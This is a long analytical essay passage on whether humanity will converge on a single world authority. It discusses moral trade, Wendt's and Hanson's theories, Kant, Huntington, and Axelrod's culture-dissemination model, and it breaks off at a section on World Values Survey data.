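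The gains can be very large when groups value different things. In an example from Forethought, most people want a pleasant and familiar kind of utopia, while a minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible. If the majority had the Milky Way and the minority had all the other reachable galaxies, each would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups can also share the same resources. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might create a society whose members have both.

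Trade and compromise could become harder as people around the world come to have more similar concerns. For example, two people who both care about worship but serve different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Rising wealth might help because, as Assadi notes, people usually value each extra unit of wealth less as they grow richer, so fighting over it becomes less attractive and more bargains become acceptable. This depends on present human psychology, which could change. Forethought adds that some desires are never satisfied, such as a wish to own more galaxies than a rival, and that great wealth has not made people very generous so far. It estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 percent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 percent return.

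Traders must also trust each other to keep their promises. Forethought suggests that superintelligent AI could make contracts impossible to break. Assadi is less sure that technology will favour honesty over deception. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software for an imaginary nuclear disarmament inspection that had to look legitimate to expert readers while secretly giving false results. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, which would let a state take credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

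Threats are a greater danger, because they exploit what other people value. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Bob is worse off whether he complies or refuses, and he would have been safer if he had cared less. People with strong moral concerns may be especially vulnerable, since they may also be less willing to make threats themselves.

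Even rare threats could do great damage if people carry them out. Suppose that 1 percent of all resources goes into harm of this kind and the rest into good things. If a unit of harm counts the same as a unit of good, the total value is 99 minus 1, or 98 percent of the maximum. If harm counts a hundred times as much, the total is 99 minus 100, or minus 1, which is worse than a world with no good or harm at all.

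Someone would have to enforce the bargains and suppress the threats. An authority that did only this could still be a single decision-maker if nobody could challenge it, but its subjects would have to agree on what counts as a threat. Existing laws against blackmail and extortion don't cover every case where one side could gain by making the world worse by the other's standards. Forethought is not confident that people with opposed values would accept a legal system that covered all these cases, or that such a system would last.

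Moral trade would also depend on the form of the authority. Under simple majority rule, the majority could ban something a minority treasures, even if the majority hardly cares about it, and offer nothing in return. If a few people held all the power, most moral views would have no one to bargain for them. Moral trade therefore works best when many groups have something to offer or withhold, and a supreme authority could take away that bargaining power.

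## The case that a world authority grows from recognition or from a shared elite

Moral trade needs an authority to enforce its bargains, and neither economic development nor careful reflection explains who would build one. Two other accounts start from politics. The political scientist Alexander Wendt thinks that people's demand for equal standing, together with the rising cost of war, will push states to form a common authority. The economist Robin Hanson thinks that the elites of different countries have already merged into one culture, and that governments follow its opinions even though nobody can force them to. Neither account requires the world's peoples to agree on how to live.

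### What Wendt means by a world state

*Why a World State is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003) defines a world state, as Assadi does, by its monopoly on legitimate force. To create one, states would have to stop seeing each other as physical threats and treat an attack on one as an attack on all. They would also have to accept a procedure for making binding decisions about force, which means giving up the right to go to war on their own judgment.

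Almost everything else could stay as it is. National armies might carry out the common decisions, roughly as NATO members' forces do, and no single leader would be needed. Wendt (2015) adds in *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* that countries could keep control of taxation, education and culture. He thinks a completed European Union, extended to the whole planet, would qualify as a world state.

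Such a state would have the first of Bostrom's two powers if it could put down any armed challenge. It is less clear whether it would have the second, control, because Bostrom's examples of control include taxation. Control over all organized violence is probably enough, since it also determines who can take territory from whom. National armies are a harder problem. If the United States kept its own forces, a world state could overrule Washington only if American officers obeyed the world state, so its supremacy would depend on their belief that it was legitimate.

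### Why the cost of war is not enough

Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that people accept a ruler because even the weak can kill the strong. He did not apply this to states, which were much harder to destroy. Wendt adopts the political scientist Daniel Deudney's idea that nuclear missiles have made states as vulnerable as individuals, because one attack can now destroy a whole country. If states can no longer protect their people, it makes sense to organize security on a larger scale.

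Wendt argues that the state system itself produces new weapons, whereas Deudney treated them as coming from outside it. Because no authority stands above states, those that fear their neighbours must arm. A technological lead may win a war, so rivals match it or risk defeat, and weapons become more destructive whether or not anyone wants war.

Wendt sees two gaps in this argument. Nuclear states can deter each other, and they may prefer a tense standoff to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. And even if all states would be safer under a common power, they may not trust each other enough to disarm first. Hobbes explained why people should obey a state that already exists, but not how strangers who fear each other could create one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Deudney himself now rejects a world state as impractical and prefers a system of mutual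 restraints without a hierarchy that could become despotic.

### The struggle for recognition

To fill these gaps, Wendt turns to Hegel's idea that people struggle for recognition. Recognizing someone means accepting limits on how you may treat them and owing them reasons if you overstep those limits. A master does not recognize a slave in this sense. Wendt calls recognition "thin" when it gives people the same legal standing as everyone else, and "thick" when it honours what makes a person or group special. Groups want recognition too, because a foreign army may kill people simply for belonging to the wrong group.

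Wendt argues that unequal recognition is unstable, partly because people who are denied it resist when they can, and holding them down takes a lot of resources. It also fails to satisfy the people at the top. Hegel's master can take little pride in his slave's esteem because he considers the slave worthless. Wendt concedes that unequal societies have lasted for centuries, because people fear for their lives or grow up believing that they deserve no better, and he claims only that such societies fail in the long run.

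He argues that mutual recognition also creates a shared identity. When European states recognized each other's sovereignty in 1648, each gained rights that existed only because the others honoured them. They came to see themselves as a society with common rules, which they would defend against outsiders such as the Ottoman Empire.

A world state would have no outsiders for its people to define themselves against. Wendt answers that they could define themselves against humanity's violent past, as Germans define their present state partly against the Nazi one. But Germany also has foreign neighbours, so the example does not show that a rejected past is enough by itself.

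### Five stages

Wendt's five stages are problems that states must solve, and he sets no timetable for them. States may skip a stage or slip back, but he expects them to recover lost ground eventually.

In the first stage, a *system of states*, governments treat each other as enemies without rights. A much stronger state can conquer a weaker one, but if it denies the conquered people equal standing, they will eventually try to break away. Evenly matched states wear each other out until recognizing each other is less of a burden than continued rivalry. Wendt offers this as a simplified account of how European states reached the settlement of 1648.

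They then form a *society of states*, in which governments accept each other's right to exist but still fight over territory and other gains. Better weapons make even these limited wars more destructive. People also have less reason to die for their country once its existence is secure, so they press their leaders to settle disputes without war. A similar process may explain why democracies rarely fight each other, though Wendt leaves open whether every state must become a democracy.

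If this pressure succeeds everywhere, the result is a *world society*, in which all states settle their disputes peacefully. But no state has yet promised to help a victim of aggression, and a revolution could bring a violent government to power in any country. Suppose countries A and B are at peace and C threatens only B. If C conquers B, A will have a hostile army on a border that used to be safe. A therefore has a selfish reason to defend B, and B has the same reason to defend A. Wendt expects states that form such alliances to survive more often than states that stand alone.

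Once the alliance includes everyone, the world has *collective security*. Kant's peaceful federation stopped at about this point, but Wendt thinks this arrangement is still unstable. Members keep their sovereignty, so they can leave and rearm. They also keep the right to decide that certain foreigners are enemies and to kill them, so everyone else depends on their goodwill. Wendt holds that recognition is genuine only if it is an enforceable obligation that the giver cannot withdraw at will, and that only a *world state* can enforce it.

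The great powers have the least to gain from this last step. Wendt thinks they will come to accept it as smaller states and armed groups, such as North Korea and al-Qaeda, acquire more destructive weapons. Small states might also federate into new great powers. Memories of a terrible war would make a return to the old system less attractive, and governments that claimed to respect everyone's rights would be embarrassed to refuse to make that respect binding.

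This transition is the least convincing. NATO's members have relied for more than seventy years on a promise of mutual defence that no court can enforce. If a similar promise covered the whole world, countries might reasonably accept the small risk that someone would break it rather than risk a bad world state. Great powers also do not always respond to dangerous weapons by offering equality. In 2003, the United States invaded Iraq over weapons it wrongly believed Iraq had.

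### Room for national differences

Wendt expects nations to persist. People get much of their identity from the groups they belong to, and he thinks they will join a larger community only if it recognizes those groups. In 1945, most people lived in empires that denied them full standing. Decolonization increased the number of states, but it also let peoples who had never had a voice consent to common institutions. Wendt therefore counts nationalism as evidence for his theory.

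His route needs much less agreement than the convergence moral philosophers hope for. A Catholic country and a Muslim country could keep different marriage laws and schools, as long as each accepted the other's people as equals and both left decisions about war to the common authority. They would need to share one political value, that of equal standing, and some sense of belonging together.

Some national ambitions are about rank, though. Wendt's examples of thick recognition include great-power status and being God's chosen people, and not every nation can come first. His argument requires only that ambitious nations pursue their goals within the law, as rival parties do inside a country. But a nation that wants recognition as a sovereign power may see a world state as an insult rather than a fulfilment. The recent American withdrawals from international bodies also show that a leading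 power can move away from common institutions.

### How strong is the claim of inevitability?

In the January 2003 draft of *Why a World State is Inevitable*, Wendt guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 years. In the published article, he changed this to "100–200(?) years" and added that his argument does not depend on the estimate.

Wendt's historical evidence is the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's estimate that the world had about 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. This is a 3,000-fold fall, or between eleven and twelve halvings in 3,000 years. Reaching a single state would take between seven and eight more halvings, or about 2,000 years at the same average pace. The pace could change, and Wendt expects modern weapons to speed it up, but the long trend alone gives no reason to expect a world state within two centuries. Much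 of the consolidation also came through conquest, so it is poor evidence for a peaceful route.

Setbacks cannot easily refute Wendt's theory, because it counts both the merging and the breakup of states as progress. In his account, a breakup gives previously unrecognized peoples the standing they need to merge later. He admits that no available evidence is decisive and calls the theory a conjecture.

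Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, disputes Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable. Wendt helped to found constructivism, the school of international relations that emphasizes how shared ideas shape politics and how people can change those ideas. Shannon argues that a constructivist can call a world state possible but never inevitable, because free people may move history backward as well as forward. He also thinks that calling it inevitable distracts from the practical question of which conditions would make it possible.

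In his 2005 reply to Shannon, Wendt argues that thinking about the end point makes people more aware of their agency, because they can see how their daily actions help or hinder it. He says it also gives them hope and encourages them to believe that whole societies can decide their own fate. In 2003 he had written that people choose the path to the end point and affect how fast they reach it. He had warned that belief in an inevitable goal can also have terrible effects, and cited Nazism and Bolshevism as movements that tried to force history along.

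This defends people's influence over how a world state comes about, while Shannon's complaint is about the outcome itself. Probability offers a way to reconcile the two. Suppose people have a 10 percent chance each century of freely choosing a world state, and never give it up once they have it. The chance that they will have one is about 65 percent after 1,000 years and 96 percent after 3,000. The outcome is nearly certain even though people remain free. But the calculation depends on the chance never falling to zero and the world state never breaking up, and Wendt concedes that an outside shock could break it up. If world states can end, the same reasoning makes their eventual collapse nearly certain too.

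By his later talk, Wendt thought his explanation needed a moral argument. Material and political pressures might take the world as far as a peaceful system of liberal democracies that still had the right to make war. To get from there to a world state, he relies on a contradiction between liberal democratic principles and national sovereignty. If an army devastated a neighbourhood in Cleveland to clear out a gang and killed hundreds of innocent people, Americans would demand that somebody answer for it. Iraqis whose relatives died in the American invasion had no such recourse. Wendt also appeals to the democratic principle that power should be accountable to the people it affects, wherever they live.

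The moral argument is attractive, but it changes Wendt's theory. The last step now requires liberal democracy to spread almost everywhere and citizens to care enough about this inconsistency to give up control of their own defence. Wendt's route therefore depends on the convergence of values it had seemed to avoid, and its outcome depends on persuasion, as Shannon would expect.

A more recent objection draws on the British philosopher Michael Oakeshott, who distinguished between political associations whose members live under common rules without sharing any further purpose and those whose members join to pursue a shared goal. Wendt's world state looks like the second kind, since its purpose is a just order in which everyone has recognition. But people who favour a just order may still fight over who speaks for humanity.

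In February 2022, Russia vetoed a United Nations Security Council resolution calling on it to stop attacking Ukraine and withdraw. In the months that followed, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin each presented his side as the defender of international law and a stable world order. Wendt could reply that an unaccountable great power is the kind of instability he expects to push states toward a world state. But the dispute suggests that a struggle for recognition can create two rival communities that both claim to be universal. Oakeshott's first kind of association might suit a world state better, and Wendt's minimal version, which controls only violence, is close to it.

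### Does fear of war produce consent?

Much of the process Wendt describes is not peaceful. He allows that conquest could be a shortcut, because a conqueror of the whole world who then recognized everyone as equals would create a stable world state at once. He also suggests that a regional nuclear war might give humanity the painful shared memory it needs.

Still, people can sincerely agree to something out of fear. Two farmers who dread a flood may freely decide to build a dyke together. A shopkeeper who pays a gang not to burn down his shop also acts from fear, but he has not reached a consensus with the gang. An agreement made from fear of war is like the farmers' if everyone faces the same danger and nobody threatens those who stay out, but it is like the shopkeeper's if the danger comes from the people proposing it. Wendt's last stage has elements of both, since the great powers give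 up their privileges partly because others have become able to hurt them.

In a 1950 essay, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed that the English-speaking countries offer everyone a military alliance, with generous inducements to join. Once the alliance was strong enough, he thought it should threaten any great power that still refused and, if necessary, go to war. Hanson quotes the essay in *Is World Government Inevitable?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias.

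Hanson also quotes a history of imperial China that shows how much agreement fear of war can produce. During the centuries of war before unification in 221 BCE, thinkers who disagreed about almost everything else concluded that only a single monarch ruling the whole known civilized world could bring peace. Their successors accepted this for some two thousand years. The consensus was sincere, but it took the armies of the state of Qin, which conquered its rivals one after another, to turn it into a government.

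### Hanson's world elite

Hanson's other route needs no war or founding treaty. In *The World Forager Elite* (Overcoming Bias, 2020), he asks how American regulation could have held back nuclear power and aviation worldwide. He finds that regulators in most countries make similar choices, often ones he considers plainly bad. This is surprising because countries compete, so when one gives up a useful technology, the others should be keener to adopt it.

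Hanson explains this by comparing the world's elites to a band of foragers. Foragers had no formal rules for settling a problem. They gossiped until they reached a consensus, which everyone then followed because anyone who refused would lose status. All of them could speak, but prestigious members had far more influence. He thinks that well-connected people around the world now talk in much the same way, and that regulators follow the resulting consensus because they will be blamed more for a failure if they have departed from what everyone else does. Experts join the conversation, but elites can overrule them or pick the few who agree with the prevailing opinion.

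Nuclear power is a weak case for this theory, as Hanson partly concedes. The technology is close to that of nuclear weapons, so the major powers had their own reasons to restrict other countries' use of it. It also requires such a large scale that few countries could have followed an independent policy, though some did. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, Germany closed its last ones in 2023, and China continues to build them.

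In aviation, countries have practical reasons to adopt the same rules. A manufacturer whose aircraft met only one small country's standards would struggle to sell them abroad, and airlines need permission to land in many places. Hanson adds another explanation, credited to John Nye, that the few countries able to develop a new technology write the first rules and cautious regulators elsewhere copy them later. One reader of the post suggested that crashes drive regulation, because grieving relatives and their lawyers demand that governments act. Similar accidents could then lead to similar rules without a world elite.

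Human cloning fits Hanson's account better. China had capable scientists and strong reasons to compete with the West, and many people expected it to defy the consensus against cloning, but it did not. Great-power pressure is unlikely to explain this. Assadi's two explanations, copied laws and common values, are both possible. Countries also gave up little by conforming, since hardly anyone wanted a cloned child. They disagreed more when cloning had a practical use. Britain has licensed scientists to clone human embryos for medical research, while Germany forbids it.

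Hanson's most striking example is the 2020 pandemic. Early that year, public health authorities planned to treat the new virus much as they had treated others in recent decades. Elites around the world then discussed it intensely, and most governments soon adopted lockdowns and masks. Hanson argues that if officials had merely been copying good practice, they would not all have changed their minds at once without strong new evidence.

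However, officials everywhere did have some new evidence in March, when they could see overwhelmed hospitals in northern Italy. Governments facing the same danger in the same weeks might have reacted alike even if their elites had never spoken to each other. Fear of blame probably mattered too. If a country suffered badly, its minister could defend the usual policy by pointing to all the other countries that had chosen it, but would have no such defense for a different policy. Hanson includes this motive in his own theory, but it can lead officials to copy other countries even if they share no culture with them and only watch what they do.

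Several countries departed from the consensus. Sweden never imposed a general lockdown in the spring of 2020 and kept its primary schools open. Slovakia tested most of its population with cheap rapid tests that autumn, and in 2021 British researchers deliberately infected volunteers to study the disease. Hanson had listed both methods among the ideas that authorities everywhere were rejecting. The consensus seems to have delayed such experiments and kept them rare without preventing them.

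Hanson's cases show that governments often imitate each other, but not that a single elite culture is the main reason. He also chose these cases because they look alike. His theory predicts more generally that policies differ more between decades than between countries. A fair test would need a large sample of policies chosen without knowing whether they fit the prediction.

Inglehart and Welzel found a gap in basic values between highly educated Americans and Europeans, which is also evidence against a single elite. Hanson may have a much smaller group in mind, such as ministers, senior officials and prominent journalists, who could agree on policy without sharing many deeper values. But their agreement would then be little evidence that the world's peoples are converging.

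### From elite opinion to a single decision-maker

The network that Hanson describes somewhat resembles Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code, because people gain status by following the consensus and lose it by defying it. The network can also coordinate policy across many countries without a central office. But it cannot collect a tax or disarm a rebel, and a government that does not care about its reputation can ignore it. A handful of governments blocked the charge on ships' emissions.

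Elites might one day build formal institutions to enforce their common opinions. Hanson describes a system in which influence is very unequal, though its members like to call it democratic, so the public could see these institutions as the work of a distant class. Such an authority could arise without conquest but lack the consent of most people living under it.

### Why Hanson fears a monoculture

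Hanson does not welcome the unity he describes. He thinks governments try far too few alternatives to learn which policies work best, and that respectable people across the world will consider hardly any more ideas than those in a single country. If every country adopts the same rule, nobody can compare its results with those of a different one.

In later essays, he extends this worry from policies to values and calls the problem "cultural drift". He thinks that cultures used to improve by a process like natural selection. There were many of them, with different customs, and those with harmful customs tended to suffer famine or defeat, or to copy more successful neighbours. Today there are far fewer separate cultures, and wealth and peace protect them from their mistakes. Fashion and activism also keep changing their values quickly. He expects that without enough variety and selection to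 weed out bad changes, values will drift toward ones that a society cannot survive on.

Having several independent cultures reduces the risk that all of humanity adopts a ruinous custom at once. Suppose each culture has a one in ten chance of adopting such a custom in a given century. With ten independent cultures, the chance that all of them do so in the same century is one in ten billion. With only one culture, the chance is one in ten, and that culture would have no neighbour to imitate.

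Hanson's main example is falling birth rates. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. If women average 1.4, each generation is about two-thirds the size of the one before, and after three generations, about 30 percent of the original size. He thinks small, separate religious groups with large families, such as the Amish, may eventually replace the dominant culture. That prediction implies the monoculture is still incomplete.

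However, selection is a poor guide to which values are good. In the past it often favoured societies skilled at war, and many people would accept a smaller population in exchange for women's education and free choice. People can also notice a harmful trend and try to change it before it destroys them. Cities, firms and religious communities can experiment within a shared culture. Hanson's argument is stronger as a warning against making every society alike than as a defence of the pressures that once constrained them.

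The same worry applies to Wendt's world state. It would leave each nation its own culture and so might preserve a great deal of variety, but by ending war it would remove one of the main forces that used to eliminate failing societies. Hanson thinks some world government is very likely in the long run, but he advises against starting one before people have become much better at coordinating.

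## The case that differences last

Hanson worries that the world's cultures are merging into one. Other thinkers look at the same spread of trade, technology and formal institutions and conclude that peoples will stay distinct. Some even think this spread helps keep them distinct.

### Kant on language, religion and despotism

In his essay *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant wrote that every state would like to secure lasting peace by ruling the whole world, but that differences of language and religion keep peoples from merging under such a ruler. These differences also breed hatred and provide pretexts for war, but Kant preferred even a world of rival states to one in which the strongest had absorbed the rest. He argued that laws lose their force as a government extends its reach, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's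 translation) and finally collapse into anarchy.

Kant's point about size is much less convincing today. He wrote when a letter could take months to cross an empire, and India and China now each govern more people than were alive in his day. His fear of despotism is still more persuasive. India shows that a very large government can be elected, but a universal monarchy would remove the option of moving abroad, which Indian dissidents still have.

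Kant nevertheless expected people to grow closer in their moral principles as culture developed, and to reach a common understanding about peace. In a footnote he called "different religions" an expression as odd as "different moralities", because he believed that creeds and holy books vary while true religion is the same for everyone. But he also defended separate states, and thought peace would come from a balance among vigorous rivals without weakening them all.

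Kant thought a world republic was the rational choice but that states reject it in practice, so he settled for a growing alliance of free republics that would prevent war and leave each member its own laws. In a 1784 essay, he had hoped for a federation with a "united power". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas reads the later alliance as a stage on the way to a world republic.

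Two of Kant's other remarks weaken the link between shared values and shared government. He wrote that even a nation of devils could establish a state if they were intelligent, because good laws can set selfish aims against each other, so people can live under one authority without agreeing on morality. He also denied that agreement is enough to create a state. Each person may want to live under law, but all of them must want it together, and something has to unite their separate wills, which Kant expected would in practice be force.

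### Modern without becoming Western

The best-known modern argument that differences last is *The Clash of Civilizations?* by the American political scientist Samuel Huntington (1993). It defines a civilization as the broadest cultural group with which people strongly identify, short of humanity itself. Huntington counted seven or eight: Western, Confucian, Japanese, Islamic, Hindu, Slavic-Orthodox, Latin American and possibly African. Their members hold different views about God, the family, authority and the individual. These views formed over centuries, and Huntington considered them much harder to change than political opinions, writing that a communist can become a democrat but a Russian cannot become an Estonian.

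Huntington agreed with modernization theorists that most societies would become modern. But *The West* (Huntington, 1996) rejected the idea that modernization would make them Western, along with the idea that American films, food and clothes were doing so. *The west and the rest* (Huntington, 1997) developed the historical argument. Western civilization emerged in the eighth and ninth centuries and began to modernize only in the eighteenth. Western Christianity, the separation of church and state, the rule of law and representative assemblies all came before modernization, so another society could presumably modernize without them. Huntington named Japan, Singapore, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia as countries that had done so. A society can also borrow from another without losing its own culture, as China did when it took Buddhism from India and made it Chinese.

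This is a good reply to anyone who thinks modern life requires Western culture. It is weaker against Inglehart and Welzel, who accept that a country's heritage persists and claim only that security and education push values in a certain direction. Huntington mentions a comparison of 50 countries in which 19 of the 20 Western ones were among the 20 most individualistic, but a single comparison cannot show whether the gap is widening or closing. Taiwan, one of his examples, has since become an established democracy and in 2019 was the first place in Asia to legalize same-sex marriage.

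His evidence about language is also dated. He reported that the share of people who spoke English fell from 9.8 percent in 1958 to 7.6 percent in 1992. Current estimates, which count second-language speakers more generously, are closer to 20 percent.

Huntington described a group similar to Hanson's world elite. He called its outlook "Davos culture", after the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Switzerland, and estimated that fewer than 50 million people outside the West shared it, or about 1 percent of the world's population. He conceded that these people ran nearly all international institutions and many governments. But he expected them to lose influence at home, based on an argument by the sociologist Ronald Dore. The first leaders of many new states had studied abroad when they were young and impressionable. Their successors studied at local universities, often in the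 local language, and resented the older generation's dominance.

Elections add to the pressure on leaders to embrace local culture. Solomon Bandaranaike, an Oxford graduate raised as a Christian, converted to Buddhism and appealed to Sinhalese nationalism to lead what is now Sri Lanka. If Huntington is right, Hanson's elite can keep its shared opinions only where voters do not notice them or do not object.

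The Israeli sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt gave a less static account in *Multiple Modernities* (2000). He thought modern societies share the belief that people can remake society themselves. Each society interprets that belief through its own traditions and political struggles, so their institutions differ. The Western version came first and remains a point of reference for the others, but Eisenstadt did not regard it as the only authentic one. He even counted fundamentalist movements as modern, because they try to rebuild society through mass politics, as the Jacobins did in revolutionary France.

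Huntington argues that differences last because they are old, while Eisenstadt argues that modern life keeps producing new ones. Eisenstadt's view is harder to test, since he can count any similarity between two countries as evidence of modernity and any difference as evidence that modernity takes many forms. But it avoids a problem with Huntington's scheme, which treats very large and internally divided populations as single units.

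### How contact can sharpen identity

Huntington argued that contact between cultures often makes people more aware of their differences, though many expect it to reduce them. He borrowed an example from the political scientist Donald Horowitz. In the former eastern region of Nigeria, a man may be an Owerri Ibo or an Onitsha Ibo. In Lagos he is simply an Ibo, in London a Nigerian and in New York an African.

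The example also supports the case for convergence. Each move gives the man a wider identity, and in Lagos he belongs to the same group as people he would have considered different at home. On Huntington's account, this widening has to stop before it includes all of humanity, because people can define themselves only by contrast with others. Wendt's world state faces the same difficulty, and his answer, that humanity could define itself against its own violent past, is at least possible.

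Huntington may have been right that identity is a strong force, but national identity seems to matter more than civilization in cases he used himself. His map of Europe put eastern Ukraine on the Orthodox side with Russia, yet Russia's invasion has done some of its worst damage there. He also thought that common culture was drawing mainland China and Taiwan together, but most people in Taiwan now tell pollsters that they are Taiwanese and not Chinese. Bruce Russett, John Oneal and Michaelene Cox examined disputes between states from 1950 to 1992. Once they allowed for influences such as shared borders, alliances and trade, they found that states from different civilizations were no more likely to clash than states from the same one.

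The British scholar John Tomlinson argued in *Globalization and Cultural Identity* (2003) that globalization is one of the main forces creating cultural identities. He was answering the common view that every community once had its own identity and that global markets are washing it away. Tomlinson held that cultural identity, as a label that people claim and officials record, is itself largely a modern product. For example, a farmer may follow the customs of her valley without thinking of them as "a culture". Then the government issues her a passport, her children bring home a textbook of national history, and the family watches the national football team on television. She now has a nationality that she can be proud of or feel she must defend. Globalization spreads the schools, media and bureaucracies that create such identities.

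Tomlinson's argument is about identity, so it does little to show that values will stay different. But it does give a reason to doubt that shared values would bring political union. The farmer's grandchildren might hold nearly the same values as their counterparts across the border and still refuse to share a government with them.

### A world culture of separate states

In *World Society and the Nation-State* (1997), the sociologists John Meyer, John Boli, George Thomas and Francisco Ramirez tried to explain why countries with very different histories and incomes have such similar constitutions, ministries, school curricula and censuses. Local needs cannot easily explain this, since poor countries often adopt institutions they can barely staff. The sociologists argued that governments copy worldwide models of what a proper state looks like. Governments learn these models from United Nations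 agencies, scientists, professional bodies and campaigning organizations.

"World Society and the Nation-State" asks readers to imagine that explorers have found an unknown society on a remote island. The society would soon have a government with the standard ministries, recognition from other states and a seat at the United Nations. Economists would measure its national product. Its people would become citizens with familiar rights, and visiting experts would find and condemn familiar kinds of discrimination. None of this would depend much on what the islanders had been like before.

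Much of the copying is formal. A government may sign a convention on children's rights and still let children work in the fields. Meyer and his colleagues expected such gaps, because governments adopt the models partly to appear legitimate.

The sovereign nation-state has spread more successfully than any other model. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today. Peoples who want the world's respect learn to seek a state of their own, so the success of world culture can strengthen the divisions that a single decision-maker would have to overcome. Meyer and his colleagues added that world culture spreads so easily partly because there is no world state to dictate policy, which leaves governments and associations free to copy whatever seems most respectable.

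But the model that governments copy could change. It already includes human rights and international courts, which limit sovereignty, and the African Union borrowed parts of its design from the European Union. In principle, governments could copy shared rule as readily as they once copied the nation-state. So far, the members of both unions have remained sovereign states.

### Axelrod's model of spreading culture

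These arguments all involve something that holds peoples apart, such as religion, pride or the prestige of sovereignty. In *The Dissemination of Culture*, the American political scientist Robert Axelrod asked whether differences could last without any such force, among people who only become more alike. The article is reprinted in his book *The Complexity of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1997).

Axelrod's computer model is a grid of sites, which he compares to villages. Each site has a culture made up of several features, such as language, religion or style of dress, and each feature takes one of several possible values, called traits. With five features and ten traits, a culture is simply a list of five digits. The computer gives every site a random culture and then repeats two steps:

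1. It picks a site at random, and then one of that site's neighbours.
2. With a probability equal to the share of features on which the two already match, they interact. The first site then copies one trait on which it differed from the neighbour.

Suppose one site has the culture 82330 and its neighbour has 67730. They match on the last two of five features, so their chance of interacting is 0.4. If they do, the first site might copy the neighbour's first trait and become 62330. They now match on three features, and their chance of interacting next time is 0.6. If no other sites influenced them, they would need on average 1/0.4 + 1/0.6 + 1/0.8, or about 5.4 meetings, to become identical. Neighbours that match on no features never interact, however often they meet.

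The process stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different. Axelrod ran the model 100 times on a grid of 100 sites with five features and ten traits. The median run ended with three cultural regions. In 14 percent of runs one culture covered the whole grid, and in 10 percent more than six regions survived. Differences can therefore last even though every interaction reduces them. Surveys of national values show a somewhat similar pattern, with countries growing more alike within regions while the world as a whole grows more divided.

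The number of surviving regions depends on how many features and traits a culture has. These are the averages over ten runs on the same grid:

| Traits per feature | 5 features | 10 features | 15 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 traits | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 traits | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 15 traits | 20.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The number of regions rises with the number of traits per feature but falls with the number of features, because neighbours need only one match to begin influencing each other. With ten traits per feature, two random cultures have a 59 percent chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of having no traits in common if there are five features, but only a 21 percent chance if there are fifteen. Peoples who differ in many ways may therefore still converge, as long as they start with some small thing in common.

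Wider contact also reduces diversity. Averaged over all nine kinds of culture, 3.4 regions survived when each site had four neighbours and 1.5 when it had twelve. With five features and fifteen traits, the number of regions rose to about 23 on a grid of 12 by 12 sites, then fell as the grid grew, to about six at 50 by 50 and two at 100 by 100. Large grids take so long to settle that traits can spread further and remove most of the borders between regions.

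Because this result was so surprising, Axelrod wanted to rule out a programming error. *Aligning Simulation Models* (Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues, 1996) adapted a separately written simulation to his rules and reproduced the main findings. But the pattern does not fit a study Axelrod found of the Solomon Islands, where larger islands had more languages, roughly one more for every 190 square miles. His model left out the way languages drift apart over time.

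Axelrod saw that modern communications would erase the differences that local contact sustains if people made contact at random across the world. But people who could choose their contacts would mostly pick others like themselves, and the world might then divide into like-minded groups that had little to do with geography.

Axelrod's model also treats all traits as equally attractive. If schooling and security favour tolerance over obedience, as modernization theorists believe, tolerant traits would spread faster than the model's rules allow. The model shows only that a tendency to copy one's neighbours does not by itself guarantee a single culture.

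### What random changes do to diversity

In Axelrod's basic model, people change only by copying. Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues, in *Global culture*, added occasional random changes to represent inventions, mistakes or whims. They repeatedly let the model settle and then changed one trait at one site. The diversity Axelrod had found gradually disappeared, until one culture covered the whole grid.

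Rare random changes tend to destroy cultural borders and seldom create them. Neighbours with the cultures 11111 and 22222 have nothing in common, so they cannot interact. If a random change turns the first into 21111, they have a 0.2 chance of interacting, and the border between them may start to dissolve. A similar change inside a uniform region is usually soon reversed through interaction, because the changed site still matches its neighbours on four of the five features.

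Frequent random changes preserve diversity, because new differences appear before the old ones have faded. Klemm and colleagues calculated that a random change in a population of N agents takes about N ln(N) steps to die out or take over, where ln is the natural logarithm. Diversity survives if changes come more often than that, which means more than about once every 460 steps for 100 agents, or once every 92,000 steps for 10,000 agents.

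For eight billion people, the formula gives a threshold of about one spontaneous change per 180 billion encounters. Humanity would then stay diverse if just one person changed one trait spontaneously in the time it took everyone to have a few dozen encounters, and real people change far more often than that. If the agents are 200 countries, however, the threshold is about one change per 1,060 encounters, and nobody knows how to count an encounter between countries.

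The diversity that survives in this way never settles, because cultures keep forming, spreading and breaking up. The model therefore doesn't support the idea that seven or eight ancient civilizations will persist as they are. Campos, Reia and Fontanari (2025), in *Non-equilibrium phase transition and cultural drift in the continuous-trait Axelrod model*, reached a similar conclusion using a model in which traits such as opinions vary along a scale and people copy them imperfectly. Large simulated societies stayed fragmented and kept changing. They infer that true convergence is highly unlikely in large societies, though each of their simulated people had only two traits and four neighbours.

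People also rarely copy one neighbour at a time. Flache and Macy (2011), in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity*, let several neighbours influence a person together and found that diversity then withstood random changes much better. Someone who picks up a foreign habit by accident is likely to give it up if everyone nearby does things the old way. They concluded that the world's diversity may depend on groups' ability to discourage their own members from experimenting. That would be uncomfortable for Hanson, who values separate cultures because they try different things.

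## Are national values converging? Four decades of surveys

In computer models, contact can either erase differences or preserve them, so finding out which has happened requires a record of what people believe. Since 1981, the World Values Survey has recorded people's views on religion, work, family, politics and morals in more than 100 countries. The rival theories predict different patterns in this data.

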